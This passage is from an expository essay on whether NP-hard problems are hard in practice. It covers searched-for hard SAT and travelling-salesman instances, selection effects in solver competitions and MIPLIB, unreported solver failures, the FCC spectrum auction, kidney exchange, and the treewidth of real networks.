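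Fravel and colleagues used SAT formulas with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses of three literals, so each formula is a list of 3,000 numbers that pick out literals. An optimization program proposes a list, another program turns it into a formula, and the solvers run on it. The optimizer receives only the running time, with no information about logic or how the solvers work, and makes its next proposals more like the ones that took longest. The researchers first tried up to 256 general-purpose optimizers, then gave the most promising ones five runs of 100,000 attempts each.

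They also had to define hardness. Strictly speaking, no single formula is hard, since some program has the answer stored and prints it at once. They therefore used the time taken by the fastest of three solvers with different strengths. MiniSat is a plain CDCL solver. The second combines the CDCL solver CaDiCaL with a program that detects symmetries. The third, CryptoMiniSat, can also reason about whether an odd or even number of variables are true. Using the fastest time matters because solvers can differ greatly on the same formula. MiniSat takes over a minute on the pigeonhole formula for 12 pigeons and 11 holes, while the solver that detects symmetries takes 0.009 seconds.

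A typical random formula of this size takes about 0.01 seconds to solve. The table compares some harder ones. Its last column gives the time for march, a solver that the search did not use. March tests the consequences of many possible guesses before making one.

| Formula | Variables and clauses | Fastest of three solvers (seconds) | march (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest random draw with 1,000 clauses | 200 and 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
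| Hardest random draw, number of clauses varied | 200 and 852 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| One random formula at the critical ratio | 200 and 854 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Found by search | 200 and 1,000 | 12.0 | 0.63 |
| Found by search, number of clauses varied | 200 and 889 | 11.1 | 0.42 |
| Van der Waerden formula | 160 and 7,308 | over 60 | over 60 |

The hardest formula from the search took 26 times as long to solve as the hardest one from random sampling with the same number of attempts. The comparison slightly favours the search, which received more computing time because slow formulas take longer to test. Still, around 100,000 random draws had produced nothing comparable. When the search could also change the number of clauses, it settled on 889, or 4.4 per variable, which is close to the critical ratio, even though it was guided only by running times. The ratio only partly explains the difficulty,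 since the random formula at the critical ratio was more than ten times easier.

Fravel and colleagues then ran the same three solvers on all 498 formulas of this size or smaller from the SAT competitions of 2002 to 2025. Of these, 387 (78%) were easier than the weaker of their own two best formulas. The formulas that were at least as hard all came from seven families that experts had built to be difficult, typically by hiding a contradiction that depends on counting or parity. No formula from a practical application came close. This is weak evidence about applications, however, because few industrial formulas are so small. A formula with at most 200 variables is more likely to be in the archive because somebody designed it to be hard for solvers.

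The last column of the table shows how much hardness depends on the solver. The solver march settled both formulas from the search in under a second. Fravel and colleagues responded by running a new search against four solvers, including march. The best formula it found took the fastest of the four 1.36 seconds, over 130 times as long as a typical draw. That is far less than 12 seconds, but none of the four solvers could settle the formula quickly.

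The gains on the other problems varied. For a scheduling problem in which 10 jobs pass through 5 machines, the search found an instance that took a leading commercial solver 239 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the hardest of 100,000 random instances. For the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once, the search did only two to three times better than random sampling. The SAT experiments alone used about 25,000 hours of processor time, though much of this went on comparing optimizers. It is unknown whether the approach works at much larger sizes, because every attempt becomes slower as the instances become harder.

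### Twenty cities and two hundred

The fourth problem was finding the travelling salesman's shortest tour. The standard program for finding a provably shortest tour is Concorde, which has solved instances with tens of thousands of cities. Fravel and colleagues varied the 190 distances between 20 cities to search for instances that slow Concorde down. The distances did not have to match the positions of points on a map. Because Concorde makes random choices, they also timed each resulting instance with random choices not used in the search. This was necessary, since one instance's solving time dropped from 10 seconds to 1.3.

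Their main result survived with 8 seconds. For comparison, they ran Concorde on 58 instances from TSPLIB, the classic collection of test cases, with up to 300 cities each. The median running time was about a tenth of a second, and the hardest instance, with 229 cities, took 2.2 seconds. In a separate experiment with a wider range of distances, the search found a 20-city instance that took 12.9 seconds.

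However, a textbook method that builds up the best routes through ever larger sets of cities can solve any 20-city instance in about 200 million steps, or roughly a second. It would be far too slow for 229 cities. The 20-city instances are therefore hard for Concorde but not hard in general. They are also easy to solve approximately. On the 8-second instance, a simple method that repeatedly improves a random tour came within 1% of the shortest length in 262 of 300 attempts, so a delivery company that only wanted a good route would not notice that the instance was unusual.

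Instances designed by mathematicians can slow Concorde much more than those found by automatic search. *Hard to solve instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (Hougardy and Zhong, 2020) places points at regular intervals along the sides of an equilateral triangle and along the three lines from its corners to its centre. Concorde needs several days to solve such an instance with about 200 points, over a million times as long as it needs for a TSPLIB instance of similar size.

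Hougardy and Zhong had reason to expect their instances to be hard for Concorde. The program first solves an easier version of the problem, in which a tour may use half of one link and half of another. No real tour can be shorter than this solution, and Concorde then has to close the gap between this bound and the best tour it has found. Hougardy and Zhong proved that as they add points in suitable proportions, the length of the shortest tour approaches 4/3 of the bound. Many mathematicians conjecture that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 when no detour is shorter than the direct route.

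For a slightly modified version of these instances, they also proved what the shortest tour looks like. So someone who understands the construction can write down an answer that Concorde would take days or longer to confirm. The pigeonhole formulas are similar in this respect.

The instances in this family also get harder quickly as the number of points grows. The data page for Hougardy's *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* gives a slowdown factor of about $10^{27}$ for 1,000 points. That must be an extrapolation, because even $10^{27}$ millionths of a second is more than a thousand times the age of the universe. The data comes with code that generates instances of any size, so anyone can now produce one in a moment.

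### Ciphers

Cryptographers deliberately make hard instances. The cipher AES encrypts a message by splitting it into 16-byte blocks and putting each block through ten or more similar rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four (except in the last round) and combines the result with part of the key. If you know a block and its encrypted version, you can write a formula satisfied by exactly the keys that turn the first into the second. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values.

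The circuit for AES repeats a few small components many times, but its designers arranged them so that after two rounds, every byte depends on every byte of the original block. A solver that has all but a few bits of the key right gets an output that looks unrelated to the correct one, so it has little evidence that it is close. Community structure in a formula doesn't help the solver if the designer has chosen the links between modules to spread every change throughout the circuit.

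Nobody has proved that breaking AES is hard. The evidence that it is hard is that many capable people have tried and none has published a practical attack. Selective reporting is less of a worry here than usual, because a practical attack would make its discoverer famous, although an intelligence agency might keep one secret.

Designers can also make a cipher harder to break by lengthening its key, which adds far more work for an attacker than for the key's owner. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, a challenge number of 829 bits, but ordinary RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits.

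### Hard instances without an adversary

These experiments establish that people can produce small instances that are hard. They don't measure how often anyone meets such an instance in practice, because the researchers replaced the process that generates real-world instances with one of their own. A 12-second formula produced by an optimizer is no more representative of an engineer's work than Goldberg's formulas were.

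A stronger argument is that hard instances hardly ever arise unless someone sets out to create them. *Heuristica*, an essay named after Impagliazzo's world in which NP problems are easy on average, compares such instances to the doctored images that fool image classifiers. In that world, finding a hard instance is a hard problem. If real-world processes actively produced hard instances, they would have to do about as much work as solving them takes, and it is unclear why those processes would be adversarial. If instances arise by chance, hard ones are rare enough to ignore.

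The automatic search fits this description fairly well. Even the less demanding procedure that Fravel and colleagues recommend takes at least a few hundred hours of computing to find instances that delay a solver by seconds or minutes. But Hougardy and Zhong's triangles take no effort to produce once somebody has had the idea, and a computer can generate an RSA key in well under a second. If such keys are secure, the essay's premise is false and we do not live in Heuristica. Chance can produce hard instances too, since random formulas near the critical ratio are normally hard.

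Hard instances can arise in practice without an adversary, even though problems from nature and business are not random formulas and rarely involve ciphers. For example, SAT solvers struggle to check multiplier circuits, whose designers only wanted to multiply numbers.

Zdeborová suggests a more general way in which people could produce hard instances without meaning to. The constraints usually come with the task, while the variables stand for things that cost money, so a competitive design will have as few variables as possible. For example, an airline with a fixed timetable might sell aircraft until it can only just cover its flights. This would move its scheduling problem towards the boundary between solvable and unsolvable, where random formulas are hardest. This pressure to cut costs works against the engineering filter. Zdeborová offers the idea only as a possibility and gives no measurements.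 A timetable also has far more structure than a random formula, so scheduling problems near the boundary may not be hard at all.

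## Which problems are tried, kept and reported

Most published figures on solver performance come from competitions and shared libraries of test cases. The organisers mainly want to find out which solver is best, so they remove many of the easy cases, which every solver settles quickly. Competition scores can therefore make practical problems look harder than they are. People who use solvers at work have less reason to publish results, and their failures mostly stay private, so the list of published applications can make practical problems look easier than they are.

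### How test cases get into a library

The annual SAT Competition gets many of its formulas from the competitors. According to SAT Competition's *Benchmarks*, each team in the main track must submit 20 formulas that no earlier competition has used. At least ten must be too hard for the solver MiniSat to settle in a minute but easy enough for the team's own solver to settle in an hour. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* calls these formulas "interesting".

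The organisers may then filter the submissions again. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that 27 authors submitted 1,260 new formulas to that competition. The organisers dropped the 248 that MiniSat solved in under ten minutes. From the other 1,012 they drew about 14 per author, balancing satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas where they could. One author had submitted 393 formulas about binary arithmetic and another 16 about tournaments, and the organisers took 14 from each. None of the 40 formulas about the puzzle game Flood-It got in, presumably because MiniSat had solved them all. The organisers added 100 formulas from earlier years, for a total of 400.

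The winner, a version of the solver Kissat, settled 264 of the 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. The way the formulas were selected may partly explain why this score, 66%, looks low for a technology that is supposed to handle practical formulas routinely. If Kissat would also have settled all 248 of the dropped formulas and 66% of the 1,012 that remained, its score on everything submitted would have been about 73%. Even that would not be the success rate in everyday use, because the competitors had chosen many of their submissions to be of middling difficulty.

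Other competitions have similar rules. In answer set programming, a user states a problem as logical rules and a solver searches for a set of facts that fits them. *The Seventh Answer Set Programming Competition* (Gebser, Maratea and Ricca, 2019) describes how the organisers ran three reference solvers on the available instances and left out the "very easy" ones, which would not have helped to rank the competitors. They sorted the rest into four classes, the easiest for instances that all three solvers finished in under two minutes and the hardest for those that none finished in 40 minutes. They wanted 20 instances of each problem, with at least four from each class. Where enough instances were available, at least a fifth of the test therefore came from the hardest class.

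That competition dropped one practical problem, assigning the steps of a business process to staff, because it had become too easy. While the organisers and submitters were checking the entries, somebody devised a better way to encode it, and most of the instances turned out to be very easy. Gebser and colleagues add that the problem itself isn't trivial, but there was no time to collect harder instances. The new encoding would have helped a team that had to schedule its staff, but because of the hardness filter it couldn't raise any solver's score.

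The organisers of the 2026 competition for pseudo-Boolean problems, which are linear constraints on variables that can only be 0 or 1, counted an instance as easy if every solver in a small representative group settled it within a minute. According to CRIL's *Benchmarks selection*, 7,430 of 20,906 yes-or-no instances (35.5%) and 15.4% of the optimisation instances were easy. The steering committee decided that easy instances should make up at most 20% of the selection. A solver that settled every easy instance and half of the others would settle 68% of the whole pool of yes-or-no instances, but 60% of a selection in which 20% were easy.

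A less strict rule applies to SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to formulas about arithmetic and other subjects. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, state that the main track excludes every benchmark that all solvers settled in under a second in the competitions from 2018 to 2024. They also prefer benchmarks with an intended use outside the field. A collection made up of real applications can therefore be harder than those applications usually are.

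Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues (2015) complained in *ASlib* that competitions emphasise instances that are hard for current solvers, to encourage new ideas. They study how to choose the best solver for each instance, so they wanted test data with the mix of easy and hard instances that people meet in practice. A single solver's score also understates what the field as a whole can do. In one track of the 2014 SAT Competition, the best of 35 solvers settled 77% of 300 formulas, but someone who always picked the right solver for each formula could have settled 92%.

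### A library that also removes the hardest cases

MIPLIB is the standard library for mixed-integer programming, which is integer linear programming but with some quantities allowed to be fractions. *MIPLIB 2017* (Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues, 2019) describes how a committee compiled the sixth edition. After a public call, 66 people sent in 3,670 new instances, and the committee added 2,051 left over from the previous edition. It ran eight solvers on each of the 5,721 instances for up to four hours, which took almost 40 years of processor time. Of these instances, 20% were finished by all eight solvers and 34% by none.

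How easy an instance was depended heavily on the solver. More instances were finished within two seconds by the fastest of the eight solvers for each instance than within four hours by the slowest. Each solver was the fastest on at least one instance.

The committee first removed 55 instances that became trivial after simple tidying. It thinned out large groups of similar instances, which left 2,182, and selected 1,065 of these for the main collection. It then chose 240 of the 1,065 as a benchmark set for comparing solvers. It made these choices by solving a series of integer programs.

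An instance was eligible for the benchmark set only if at least one solver had finished it within four hours and the median solver had needed more than ten seconds. The committee excluded 1,958 instances as too hard and 741 as too easy. Other rules excluded instances with troublesome numbers or inconsistent results.

The benchmark set can therefore make practical integer programs look more solvable than they are, because all 240 of its instances had been solved before it was published, whereas a third of the original submissions could not be solved by any of the eight solvers. It can also make solvable problems look slower to solve, because the committee deliberately favoured instances that were hard for all the solvers. Typical running times on the set will therefore be longer than on the submissions that the solvers could finish.

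MIPLIB exists to collect challenging instances, so the submissions were not a fair sample of everyday work either. Gleixner and colleagues did not try to preserve the mix of problems submitted. They allowed at most five instances from any group of similar ones, and limited problems whose variables are all yes-or-no choices to 20%, since these are often academic puzzles. They warn that average performance on the benchmark set is a bad guide to which solver suits a particular application. It is an equally bad guide to how often solvers succeed in practice.

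### Failures that nobody writes up

A reader commenting on Fortnow's 2024 post about "Practica" on Computational Complexity wrote that SAT solvers often fail in practice, and that people tend not to publish this because failure isn't news. It is also difficult to work out why a solver failed, and without an explanation that applies to other cases there is nothing to publish.

If the reader is right, most published failures will be ones that somebody can explain. Every survey includes the pigeonhole formulas because Haken proved a theorem about them. An engineer whose solver runs all weekend on a circuit formula for no apparent reason has no theorem to publish, so doesn't write a paper. Solver researchers had told Fortnow that the hard problems are the ones people designed to be hard. The literature would give that impression even if many ordinary problems were hard, because people can explain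 why the designed ones are difficult.

Another reader, who claimed only "very limited experience", thought that whether a problem is hard in practice is often a matter of sociology. It is easy to construct small formulas with a recognisable pattern that no SAT solver can handle. Solver developers ignore them because they don't occur in industry. But people who translate their problems into formulas know to avoid these patterns, which gives developers even less reason to work on them. The reader compared this to archery with a helpful partner who places the target, whereas in cryptography the partner moves it away.

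This is more than a selection effect, because the solvers themselves become faster on the kinds of formula that people send them. The competition rules may strengthen this tendency, since each team has to contribute formulas that its own solver can solve. A solver's record on familiar formulas would then be a poor guide to its performance on a new kind of problem whose users haven't learned what to avoid.

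The reader probably exaggerated the neglect. *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026) reports that the winner of the main track in 2026 combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetry. Pigeonhole formulas are easy for solvers that can detect their symmetry, so authors do work on at least one pattern that is famous from contrived formulas. Both comments are only opinions, and neither reader gave a number of failures or named a case. They are evidence that people in the field recognise the problem, but not of its size.

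### Kun's examples

In a 2023 post in Halfspace, Jeremy Kun found it strange that people who call NP-hard problems solved keep mentioning the travelling salesman problem, because he had never heard of anyone who really needed to solve it in practice, whereas packing and scheduling problems are everywhere. Kun was not inclined to exaggerate the difficulty of NP-hard problems, since in 2017 he had published "NP-hard does not mean hard". The travelling salesman problem's fame may owe something to the quality of the programs that solve it.

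Rounding errors were one reason Kun's team at Google split up its single model of the company's data centres. An integer programming solver decides where to search next partly by comparing ratios of numbers in the model. When a ratio falls below about $10^{-16}$, the computer's rounding errors become as large as the ratio.

The margin at which the solver may stop caused a subtler problem. Suppose the solver may stop once it has proved that a billion-dollar plan is within 0.01% of the cheapest. The plan could waste \$100,000, enough to buy a thousand unnecessary memory sticks at \$100 each, and the solver would still report success. Kun says that the people at Google responsible for the small decisions complained, correctly, that the solver was making stupid ones.

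Kun thinks a slightly better solver or model would not have fixed this, because closing the last part of the gap is nearly a brute-force search.

Kun's second example is package managers such as Conda. The leading ones rely on CDCL, but general-purpose solvers were too slow for them. The developers of one such tool, PubGrub, had to write a CDCL solver from scratch so that they could add rules of thumb specific to software packages. Kun says this work was needed to get acceptable speed even on collections of modest size. Package management is therefore a real application of CDCL, but that doesn't mean that a programmer can hand such a problem to an existing solver and expect an answer.

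His third example, scheduling ranger patrols, had a precedent in counterterrorism. Milind Tambe's group had planned airport security patrols by treating them as a game between the patrol and an attacker, and solving the game with integer programming. Lily Xu and her colleagues started from this approach when they turned to poaching. Tambe's group ran into the same size limit as Xu's in its counterterrorism work, and both groups had to split the problem up. In such cases, researchers can at least publish the failure as the reason for a new method.

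These examples, which Kun took from his own work and from interviews for a book, show that experienced people with good solvers run into limits on problems that nobody designed to be hard. He chose them to make a point, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are.

### How splitting a problem hides a failure

Splitting a problem can turn one failure into several successes. For example, a company might have to choose a building and then fill it with server racks. The table gives the costs in millions of dollars.

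| Building | Cost of building | Cheapest suitable racks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 17 |

A single model of both decisions would choose building B, for a total of $17 million. Suppose that model is too large for the solver, so the planners use one model to choose the building and then another to choose the racks. The first selects A because it is cheaper, and the second finds the cheapest racks that fit in A, for a total of $19 million. The solver has proved each answer optimal for its own model, and the log contains no errors or unfinished runs, but the company pays $2 million too much. The extra cost appears in the rack budget, where it looks like the normal price of equipping a building.

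Planners often have good reasons to accept this. Kun thought that the large-scale features of a data centre shouldn't affect any individual rack very much, so planning the two separately made sense in many cases. But his team still had to split the problem in a way the business could accept.

Splitting problems also inflates the recorded success rate. Suppose engineers start with 100 questions and the solver can answer 80 of them, a success rate of 80%. They then split each of the other 20 into five parts that it can answer. The log now contains 180 successes. If it also contains the 20 original runs that timed out, the success rate is 90%, and if someone has deleted those runs, it is 100%.

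The loss from splitting can sometimes be estimated. When an integer programming solver runs out of time, it can usually still report a lower bound, a score that no plan can go below. If the solver stopped on the single model with a lower bound of 16, and someone kept that bound, the planners would know that their plan, with a score of 19, was at most 3 above the best possible one. At Google, rounding errors might also have made the bound unreliable. The researchers who scheduled patrols avoided the loss by proving that their split versions still gave an optimal answer.

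### The missing denominator

Measuring how often solvers fail in practice requires knowing how many questions people wanted to answer and how many the solver answered. Competition results can't provide this information, because the organisers choose the questions, but records of ordinary use come closer.

According to *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024), StarExec, a computing cluster that hosted more than 60 solver competitions, ran between 500,000 and several million solver calls a week. Logging solver runs on a large scale is therefore technically feasible. But StarExec served researchers in automated reasoning, who run the same test formulas many times to compare versions of a solver, so a failure rate from its logs would mostly measure how hard their test collections are.

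The NEOS server is more promising because anyone can use it for free to solve an optimisation problem. Gleixner and colleagues report that people solved more than a million integer programs on it between 2014 and 2016. The server's contributors to MIPLIB collected those that were written in the AMPL modelling language and had taken more than five minutes, and found 14,571. If all of the million had been in AMPL, only about 1.5% would have been slow. A rate that low would be good evidence that most of the problems people bring to a solver are easy, but the true rate could be several times higher, because some users wrote their problems in other ways and the share in AMPL isn't given. There is also no count of the runs that failed.

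The contributors then removed the instances whose size was furthest from the average, along with suspected duplicates. This left 6,531 instances, from which they sampled 710 for MIPLIB. Although the collection started from slow instances, this filtering may have removed some of the most difficult ones, if the largest were also the hardest.

Companies that sell solvers may know about more failures than the literature reports. Nearly 50 of the instances submitted to MIPLIB came from the user support departments of two commercial solvers, and customers presumably contact user support when they have trouble with a model. But people who ask for help aren't a random sample of users either, because many whose models run smoothly never get in touch, and some whose models fail give up without asking.

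A service that runs solvers automatically could produce much better figures, because it can log every query whether or not anyone complains. It would also have to state its time limit. In 2024, engineers at Amazon's cloud division told the organisers of the SAT Competition that the limits in the tracks for solvers running on many processors were too long for most of their applications. They suggested 1,000 seconds on a single large machine and 200 seconds in the cloud, and the 2026 competition used both limits, as SAtRes reports. The main track still allows 5,000 seconds, so a formula that takes an hour counts as solved there, although a service that needs an answer in three minutes would record a timeout. The engineers' feedback, as Heule and colleagues summarise it, did not include the share of their own queries that time out.

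One such rate, reported with the time limit and the number of queries, would be more informative about everyday work than another competition score. It would also help fill in the odds formula, which needs the rate at which hard problems enter the record. But engineers who expect a question to time out may never send it to the service. To find those questions, someone would have to ask the engineers what they had wanted to know before they simplified the model.

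## Problems set by nature, markets and law

If people mostly pose problems they expect to solve, solvers should do worse on problems that their users did not choose. Users have no choice at all in few real cases, but sometimes geography, illness or evolution supplies the instances. One of the best-documented cases is an auction of television channels in which the law protected every station that wanted to stay on the air.

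### Fitting television stations into fewer channels

In 2012 the US Congress passed a law that let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator, buy channels from television stations and sell them to wireless internet companies. The auction ran from March 2016 to April 2017. In *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*, Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2017) describe the software they built for it. The stations that kept broadcasting had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another. The FCC could not make this easier by leaving out a station that was hard to place, because the law guaranteed each one interference-free coverage on some channel. Which stations interfered depended on the location and power of their antennas.

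The FCC first offered each station a high price for its licence, then lowered the price round by round. A station could accept the lower price or leave the auction and keep broadcasting. Before each reduction, the software had to check that the station would still fit alongside every station certain to stay on the air. If it would not, its price froze, and the FCC would have to buy the licence at that price. Suppose one channel is left for three stations in a line, and the middle one interferes with both others. If the middle station leaves the auction first, neither of its neighbours fits any longer, so both their prices freeze.

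These checks are NP-complete colouring problems, with channels as colours. The auction involved almost 3,000 stations in the United States and Canada and about 2.7 million rules of the form "station A cannot use channel X if station B uses channel Y". Newman and colleagues turned each check into a SAT formula with a variable for each station-channel pair. A formula for all the stations and the channels up to 36 had 73,187 variables and 2.9 million clauses.

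The FCC wanted prices to fall at least twice per working day, which left one minute for each check. Newman and colleagues tested solvers on 10,000 problems from simulated auctions, leaving out the trivial ones where the new station fitted without another station moving. The two leading integer programming solvers settled fewer than half within a minute, and the best of 20 existing SAT solvers settled 80%. The researchers therefore built SATFC, which runs in parallel eight solvers tuned by an automatic search on problems from the FCC's own simulations. SATFC settled 88% of the test problems within a second and 96% within a minute.

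Those percentages are very different when the trivial problems are included. The table gives averages from simulations of the national auction with three checking methods. The greedy method tests only whether the new station fits without moving any other, and picoSAT is an ordinary SAT solver.

| Method | Checks settled | Cost to the FCC, relative to SATFC |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 98.03% | 3.55 |
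| picoSAT | 99.77% | 1.50 |
| SATFC | 99.90% | 1 |

PicoSAT settled only 0.14 percentage points fewer checks than SATFC, but this added almost a billion dollars to the average cost. Even a solver with a success rate above 99% can therefore have expensive failures. In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues reported later simulations that used two models of what the stations were worth. They found that the best off-the-shelf solver would have raised costs by 22% to 45% on average.

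An earlier paper, *Solving the Station Repacking Problem* (Fréchette, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2016), reported a higher success rate for SATFC, which settled 99.6% of non-trivial problems within a minute. The test problems came from the same five simulations as the tuning problems, whereas the later test used a new simulator. That may explain part of the gap, but the solver had also changed, and the later simulations included Canadian stations. All these rates come from simulated auctions, which relied on guesses about which stations would take part and what their licences were worth to them.

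The auction's procedure also made the checks easier, because each check adds one station to a set that the software has already fitted in. In the later simulations, more than 97% of the checks on the main band of channels were trivial. A solver that could move only the new station's neighbours settled 78.5% of the earlier set of harder problems, nearly all within a tenth of a second. Of the 9,603 problems that SATFC settled in the later test, all but 121 had a solution.

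*Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, 2017) explains how the auction's designers allowed for the remaining failures. If the solver ran out of time, the FCC assumed the station would not fit and froze its price. At worst, the FCC paid too much for a station it could have kept on the air. The opposite mistake, accepting a station that did not fit, could have left the FCC with no legal way to assign the channels. Timeouts also gave the owner of a single station no reason to bid dishonestly, since the owner's best strategy was still to stay in the auction until the price fell below what the licence was worth to them.

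The FCC could not choose the stations, but it did choose which computational problem its auction would have to solve. Ideally, it would have worked out which stations were most valuable to keep on the air. A standard auction design that rewards honest bids requires solving that problem, then a similar one for every winning bidder. Leyton-Brown and colleagues could not solve even one such problem exactly at national scale, despite weeks of computing on large clusters. The design the FCC used only required checking whether a given set of stations could fit in the available channels.

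The FCC also simplified the definition of interference. Calculating how many viewers would lose reception under a single assignment of channels takes days of computer time, because signals from many stations add up. The FCC instead considered stations in pairs and allowed each to disrupt reception for at most 0.5% of the other's audience. In simulations, the combined interference was never much above 0.5%. The posing filter therefore still applied, but to the choice of rules rather than the choice of stations. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) concludes that without advanced solvers for NP-complete problems, the FCC would have needed a different kind of auction.

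Using the simpler question seems to have done little harm where anyone could measure it. Newman and colleagues could compute the ideal outcome for 218 stations in and around New York. On average, the stations that the FCC's method took off the air were worth about 5% more than those in the ideal outcome, but the method paid broadcasters 24% less than the standard honest-bidding auction would have. Nobody could make the same comparison for the whole country.

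The reporting filter is weaker here than usual, since the whole industry would have noticed if the auction had broken down. It still affects what outsiders learn about the research. Fréchette and colleagues write in a footnote that they discuss only positive results, and that they tried many other approaches without success.

### Matching kidney donors with patients

Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to give one but is medically incompatible. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is true of around 40% of living donors. In a kidney exchange, two or more such pairs form a cycle, in which each donor gives a kidney to the next pair's patient. The organisers regularly run a program that looks for the set of cycles with the most transplants. They don't choose the patients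 or decide who is compatible with whom.

Kidney exchange programs choose the maximum length of a cycle. If only two pairs may swap, the best plan is easy to find, since the task is to pair off as many points of a network as possible. The best plan is also easy to find if cycles can have any length. Each pair must then either give one kidney and receive one or stay out of the exchange, and any arrangement that satisfies this consists of cycles. However, the problem is NP-hard for any fixed maximum of three or more, because the plan has to avoid cycles that are too long.

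The British scheme and the US-wide exchange run by the United Network for Organ Sharing both limit cycles to three pairs, according to Dickerson, Manlove and colleagues (2016), in *Position-Indexed Formulations for Kidney Exchange*. The reasons are medical. Hospitals carry out all the operations in a cycle at once, so that no donor can back out after their own relative has received a kidney. A cycle of three pairs therefore puts six people in surgery together (*Approximation of barter exchanges with cycle length constraints*, 2016). Longer cycles are also more likely to fail, since one person's illness can stop every transplant in the cycle.

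If the organisers had been trying to make the computation easy, they would have set a maximum cycle length of two or no maximum at all. This counts against a strong posing filter. But a low maximum keeps the problem small. Even if every donor suited every other patient, 200 pairs could form only about 2.6 million cycles of three, compared with 388 million of four. An integer programming solver can treat each possible cycle of three as a yes-or-no choice.

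Dickerson and colleagues cite a finding by David Manlove and Gregg O'Malley that every instance from the British scheme up to October 2014 could be solved in under a second. This record covers every matching problem the scheme had faced by then, unlike competition scores or published successes, so it is much better evidence that these particular problems are easy.

The problems have been getting harder, though. A donor who comes forward without a patient of their own can start a *chain*, in which each patient's relative gives a kidney to the next patient. These operations don't have to happen at once, so chains can be longer than cycles. Dickerson and colleagues report that chains greatly increased the computing needed to find the best plan. They wanted faster methods because they expected longer chains and exchanges between countries, and because solving times were hard to predict. As the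 posing filter would suggest, people may take on larger problems once they can solve the existing ones.

Biology may also make the problem easier, because compatibility depends partly on a few attributes such as blood type. Barkel and colleagues report that the best plan can be found in polynomial time if a fixed number of attributes determines who can give to whom. *Kidney Exchange* (2025) describes a related measure of how similar participants are in real compatibility networks, the number of *vertex types*. If many patients and donors are interchangeable, an algorithm can treat them as a group. Nobody would have designed this structure. However, the theorems do not establish that it explains the speed of the solvers used in practice.

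The posing filter still affects how programs define the best plan. They often maximize the number of *planned* transplants, although some plans fail when a patient falls ill or a final laboratory test finds an incompatibility. Suppose each transplant independently has a 60% chance of passing the final checks, and a cycle goes ahead only if all its transplants pass. A cycle of three then produces 0.65 transplants on average and a cycle of two produces 0.72, but a program that counts planned transplants would still prefer the cycle of three. Researchers have developed methods that maximize the expected number of completed transplants, but that is a different problem from the one in the British record.

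### Treewidth of roads, power lines and friendships

The auction's solver benefited from geography, because most stations interfere only with others nearby. Geography may also explain why some networks have low treewidth, meaning that they are close to being trees. If low treewidth came from design, it should appear in networks that engineers build but not in those that grew without a plan.

In *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)*, Maniu, Senellart and Jog (2019) estimated the treewidth of 25 networks, some with millions of nodes. Computing exact values was infeasible, so they calculated a lower and an upper bound for each network. The table gives the bounds for seven of the networks.

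| Network | Nodes | Treewidth at least | Treewidth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid of the western US | 4,941 | 10 | 18 |
| Sample of Facebook friendships | 4,039 | 142 | 247 |
| Family tree of European royalty | 3,007 | 11 | 24 |
| Interactions between yeast proteins | 2,284 | 54 | 255 |
| Map of London | 2,099,114 | 57 | 507 |
| Conversations between Wikipedia contributors | 2,394,385 | 1,113 | 12,843 |
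| Standard test database for business software | 1,381,291 | 699 | 124,316 |

The infrastructure networks have much lower treewidth than social networks of similar size. The power grid has a treewidth of at most 18, compared with at least 142 for the Facebook sample. The London network has a treewidth of at most 507, compared with at least 1,113 for the Wikipedia conversations. These differences are too large for the loose bounds to explain.

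But design does not explain the rest of the table well. The test database has a treewidth of at least 699, even though engineers specified it. The family tree of European royalty has a treewidth of at most 24, and nobody planned those marriages as a network.

Maniu and colleagues suggest that infrastructure has low treewidth because it is sparse and nearly flat. Streets usually join nearby places, and two streets can cross without meeting only at a bridge or tunnel. You can therefore divide a city map in two by cutting relatively few streets, which is harder to do with a social network because friendships can link people anywhere. London's map has about 1.2 links per node, while the Facebook sample has about 22. For road networks, the upper bounds on treewidth grow roughly with the cube root of the number of nodes.

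All the infrastructure in the study lies on the ground, so these measurements can't separate the effect of engineering from the effect of geography. A better test would include flat networks that nobody built, such as river systems, and engineered networks that distance does not constrain. The test database is one example of the second kind, and it does not support the design explanation.

London's treewidth is also low only by comparison. The colouring method described earlier would need about 146,000 years for a network of 1,000 nodes with a treewidth of 30, and London's treewidth is at least 57. Maniu and colleagues conclude that most algorithms whose running time is exponential in treewidth are unusable even on road networks. Splitting a network into a tree-like fringe and a dense core can still help. For some infrastructure networks, the core had only about a tenth as many links as the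 original, so a slow algorithm would have much less to process.

The posing filter is clearer in the questions people ask about such data. Maniu and colleagues cite a study of more than 15 million search patterns sent to databases whose records form a network. Each pattern is itself a small network of the items someone is looking for and the links between them. Nearly all the patterns had treewidth 1, fewer than 0.003% had treewidth 2, and only one had treewidth 3. In their own study, Maniu and colleagues found that the two large collections of linked facts had treewidths of at least 836 and 28. People may ask simple questions because they expect complicated ones to fail, or because they only want to know simple things. Either way, a record of answered queries is weak evidence of how tangled the data are.

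### Proteins that evolution kept

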